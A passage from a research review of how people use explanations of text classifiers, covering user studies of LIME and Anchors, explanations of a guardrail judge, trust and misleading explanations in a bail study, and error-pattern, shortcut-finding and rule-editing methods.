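|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that reverse the label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income table was statistically significant (p = 0.014). This is weak evidence, because ten independent comparisons with no real effect would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. Participants also saw the examples twice, so practice may explain part of any gain. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for Anchors on film reviews runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11.

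An anchor shows which words are enough for a label, but not what happens without them. In one counterfactual case, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the label became negative. The anchor could not help people predict this change. Anchors gained 5.7 points on counterfactual tests overall, compared with 0.9 on forward tests, but neither gain was significant.

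Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons. On film reviews, Anchors averaged 3.9 and LIME 4.8. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated higher. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation.

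*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* compared GloVE's plain-language rules with GELPE's word-based ones in a user study. The team recruited 18 people from its own organisation, showed each one of the two explanations, and asked them to predict a guardrail model's labels for ten prompts from XSTest. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which was not a significant difference. If the groups were the same size, the difference was about two answers out of 90.

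No group worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either set of rules helped, made no difference or got in the way. People can judge for themselves whether a prompt is harmful, and they may have scored 60% that way. Following the rules could also have led to many mistakes, because GloVE's fidelity on this collection was at most 74%.

The GloVE group gave higher ratings on every measure of satisfaction, but the team reports a significant difference only in perceived usefulness (p = 0.04). With several ratings compared, one result at that level could easily be chance. The team concludes that participants struggled to understand the rules.

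### Deciding whether to trust the classifier

Trust can depend on the style of an explanation even when the classifier stays the same. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, first with automatic measures and then with a survey of 42 people recruited online.

On the automatic measures, rules had lower fidelity than lists of weighted words. A decision tree with 20 rules matched 76% to 88% of the classifier's labels, depending on how many different words it could use. A method that produced only one or two rules matched 55% to 63%. A logistic regression surrogate, which gives each word a weight, matched at least 99%. But the comparison favours logistic regression because the classifier was also a linear model that adds up word weights. Weighted words might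 imitate a classifier that responds to combinations of words much less well.

In the survey, people labelled eight reviews, four with an explanation. Cesarini and colleagues treated faster answers as a sign of usefulness. By this measure, rules were more useful than weighted words, local explanations were more useful than global ones, and Anchors did best. However, participants were judging the reviews, not predicting the classifier's output, so a hint that gave the right label would also have saved them time without explaining the classifier.

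Satisfaction followed a different pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two global explanations scored 3.04 (logistic regression) and 2.96 (decision tree), while Anchors scored 2.62 and LIME 2.55. When 39 people chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 chose logistic regression, 9 the decision tree, 2 LIME and 1 Anchors. Some said they chose an explanation because its words related to films. All four methods explained the same classifier, so these preferences reflect how sensible the words looked, not how well the classifier works.

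The bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that readers who judge rules by whether they look sensible are easy to mislead. The researchers chose which features to hide and which to show by asking 47 law students what a bail model should use. Out of 37 features, the students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

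The explanation that showed only the features the students wanted raised the share who trusted the classifier from about 10% to nearly 90%. Hiding race and gender seems to account for most of this increase, since 70% trusted the classifier when the explanation left out all four features. Only 10% did when it included all four, although that explanation was the most faithful of the three. The students' written reasons also centred on race and gender. The effect occurred even though the study had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

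The students could not have learned from the misleading rules that the classifier used race, so they were not careless. However, the data were tabular, and "race" is easy to spot as a column name. A reader of rules about text would also have to notice that a surname or a dialect word stands in for a group. The study also used only one classifier, an untrustworthy one, so someone who distrusted every model would always have been right. Testing whether honest rules lead people to the right decision would require a trustworthy one as well.

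### Finding the classifier's faults

Patterns can describe a classifier's mistakes instead of its labels. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) separate the texts a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong and look for words that are much more common in one group. Unlike a surrogate, this method requires the correct labels. Their algorithm, PREMISE, finds combinations such as "how" and "many". It can also group alternatives, as in "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour".

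PREMISE selects patterns by how much they compress the data. Suppose a system answered 10 of 20 questions wrongly, and 6 of the 20 contain "how many". Recording which six contain it takes log₂ C(20, 6) = 15.2 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the recipient already knows which questions were answered wrongly, and all six are among them, this falls to log₂ C(10, 6) = 7.7 bits. If three were answered wrongly and three correctly, it takes 2 × log₂ C(10, 3) = 13.8 bits, a saving of only 1.4 bits. PREMISE adds a pattern only if it saves more bits than are needed to describe it. This keeps the list short, because a pattern that mostly repeats another one saves little.

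The team used PREMISE on two systems that answer questions about pictures. The older one, from 2016, had trouble with counting, colours and positions such as "left". The newer one, from 2019, also had trouble with counting, but PREMISE found no error patterns involving colour or position, which suggests that the newer system handled these better.

Patterns among the correct answers can also reveal problems. The older system did well on "who took the photo", but the answer was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions about the time on a clock, because its vocabulary was so small that the expected answer was usually a placeholder for an unknown word.

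In another test, a model that finds names of people, places and organisations had an F1 score of 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on, but only 0.61 on a more varied collection. PREMISE took a few hours on ordinary hardware to describe the errors with 190 patterns. Anchors took several days on a graphics processor and produced 4,100 rules, many of them long and redundant. Some of PREMISE's patterns pointed to problems with the data and not the model. For example, "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" came from Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names.

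Hedderich and colleagues then trained the model further on five sentences for each of the 50 best patterns. Its F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after training on randomly chosen sentences. The patterns helped find examples the model could learn from, though some of the gain may come from learning the new collection's labelling conventions. A program picked the sentences, so the result doesn't show whether people would find more faults by reading the patterns than by reading a sample of errors.

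People who look at errors can also miss a shortcut that works on the test texts. If reviews that mention a certain actor are nearly always negative in both the training and the test data, a classifier that relies on the name will make few mistakes on those reviews. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, therefore search the labelled data for shortcuts.

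Their method first learns a grammar from the texts without looking at the labels. The grammar has 96 symbols, each of which can produce certain words or phrases with certain probabilities, and training adjusts the probabilities to make the texts as likely as possible. The method then uses the grammar to divide each sentence into nested phrases. Every phrase becomes a predicate Z that is true of the texts in which it occurs, and the method ranks the predicates by their mutual information with the label Y:

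I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of label and truth value. Finally, the method groups high-ranking phrases produced by the same symbol. In IMDB reviews, a single symbol produced "4/10", "10 out of 10", "my grade: d" and star ratings. A search for individual words would have treated these as separate patterns.

| Pattern in IMDB reviews | Number of reviews | Most common label |
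|---|---|---|
| Low ratings, such as "4/10" | 429 | negative, 96.8% |
| High ratings, such as "8/10" | 486 | positive, 98.8% |
| Lengths of time, such as "90 minutes" | 1,412 | negative, 76.7% |
| Names such as "Uwe Boll" | 174 | negative, 95.5% |
| Names such as "James Stewart" | 751 | positive, 88.6% |

Mutual information is higher for patterns that are more common or that better predict the label. Mentions of a length of time are a much weaker sign of a negative review than mentions of a low rating, but they occur more than three times as often, so their mutual information is roughly nine tenths as high.

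For tasks with two sentences, a second kind of grammar analyses both together and records which words one sentence replaces, adds or drops. In SNLI, for example, 695 pairs replace a verb with an incompatible one, such as "standing" with "sitting", and 92.6% of them have the label "contradiction". The computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so Friedman and colleagues left out the longest pairs, about 20% of SNLI.

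A person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. A rating such as "4/10" is fair evidence of the reviewer's opinion, although a classifier that relies on it may learn little about language. An actor's name is weaker evidence, because the same actor may appear in a good film. The patterns also describe the data, not a particular classifier. To link the patterns to classifier behavior, the team trained BERT classifiers on the same data and used the patterns to find test examples whose labels differ from the ones the patterns usually accompany. The classifiers failed on some groups of these examples. DISCO tests the link more directly by inserting a phrase into other texts.

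### Editing the rules

If people find a fault in the classifier, editing a surrogate's rules changes only the explanation, and the black box keeps making the same mistakes. RuleNN's learned rules can serve as the classifier, so editing them changes the labels directly.

Sen and colleagues gave four data scientists who knew formal logic and language-processing software the 188 crisp rules for contract sentences about communication, and asked each to select the rules whose meaning they could verify. In the HEIDL tool, they could filter and rank rules by measures such as precision and recall, add or remove predicates, and check the effect on the training contracts. Each person needed about half an hour and kept roughly six to eight rules.

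In one case, participants removed the future-tense condition from the rule about actions whose doer is a "notice" or "communication". Many of the training sentences were in the future tense, but sentences about communication do not have to be. The change raised the rule's recall by 5% while its precision stayed at about 75%. This kind of knowledge is especially useful when the training data is narrow, as IBM's contracts were.

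The team then merged the rules of every group of three participants, which gave four rule sets. Three of these sets beat the BiLSTM by about 25% in F1 score on the test contracts. The edits seem important, because in the earlier HEIDL results, crisp rules selected by a program scored slightly below a comparable neural network.

Any two of the four rule sets share two participants, so their results are not independent. Each set leaves out one person, and the set that failed to beat the BiLSTM may have failed because it lacked that person's best rules. The study covered only one label. Its participants were data scientists, so it doesn't show whether a contract lawyer with no training in logic could make similar edits. No comparison group spent the same half hour writing rules from scratch or labelling more sentences, so the gain may come from the experts' time as much as from the rules they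 started with.
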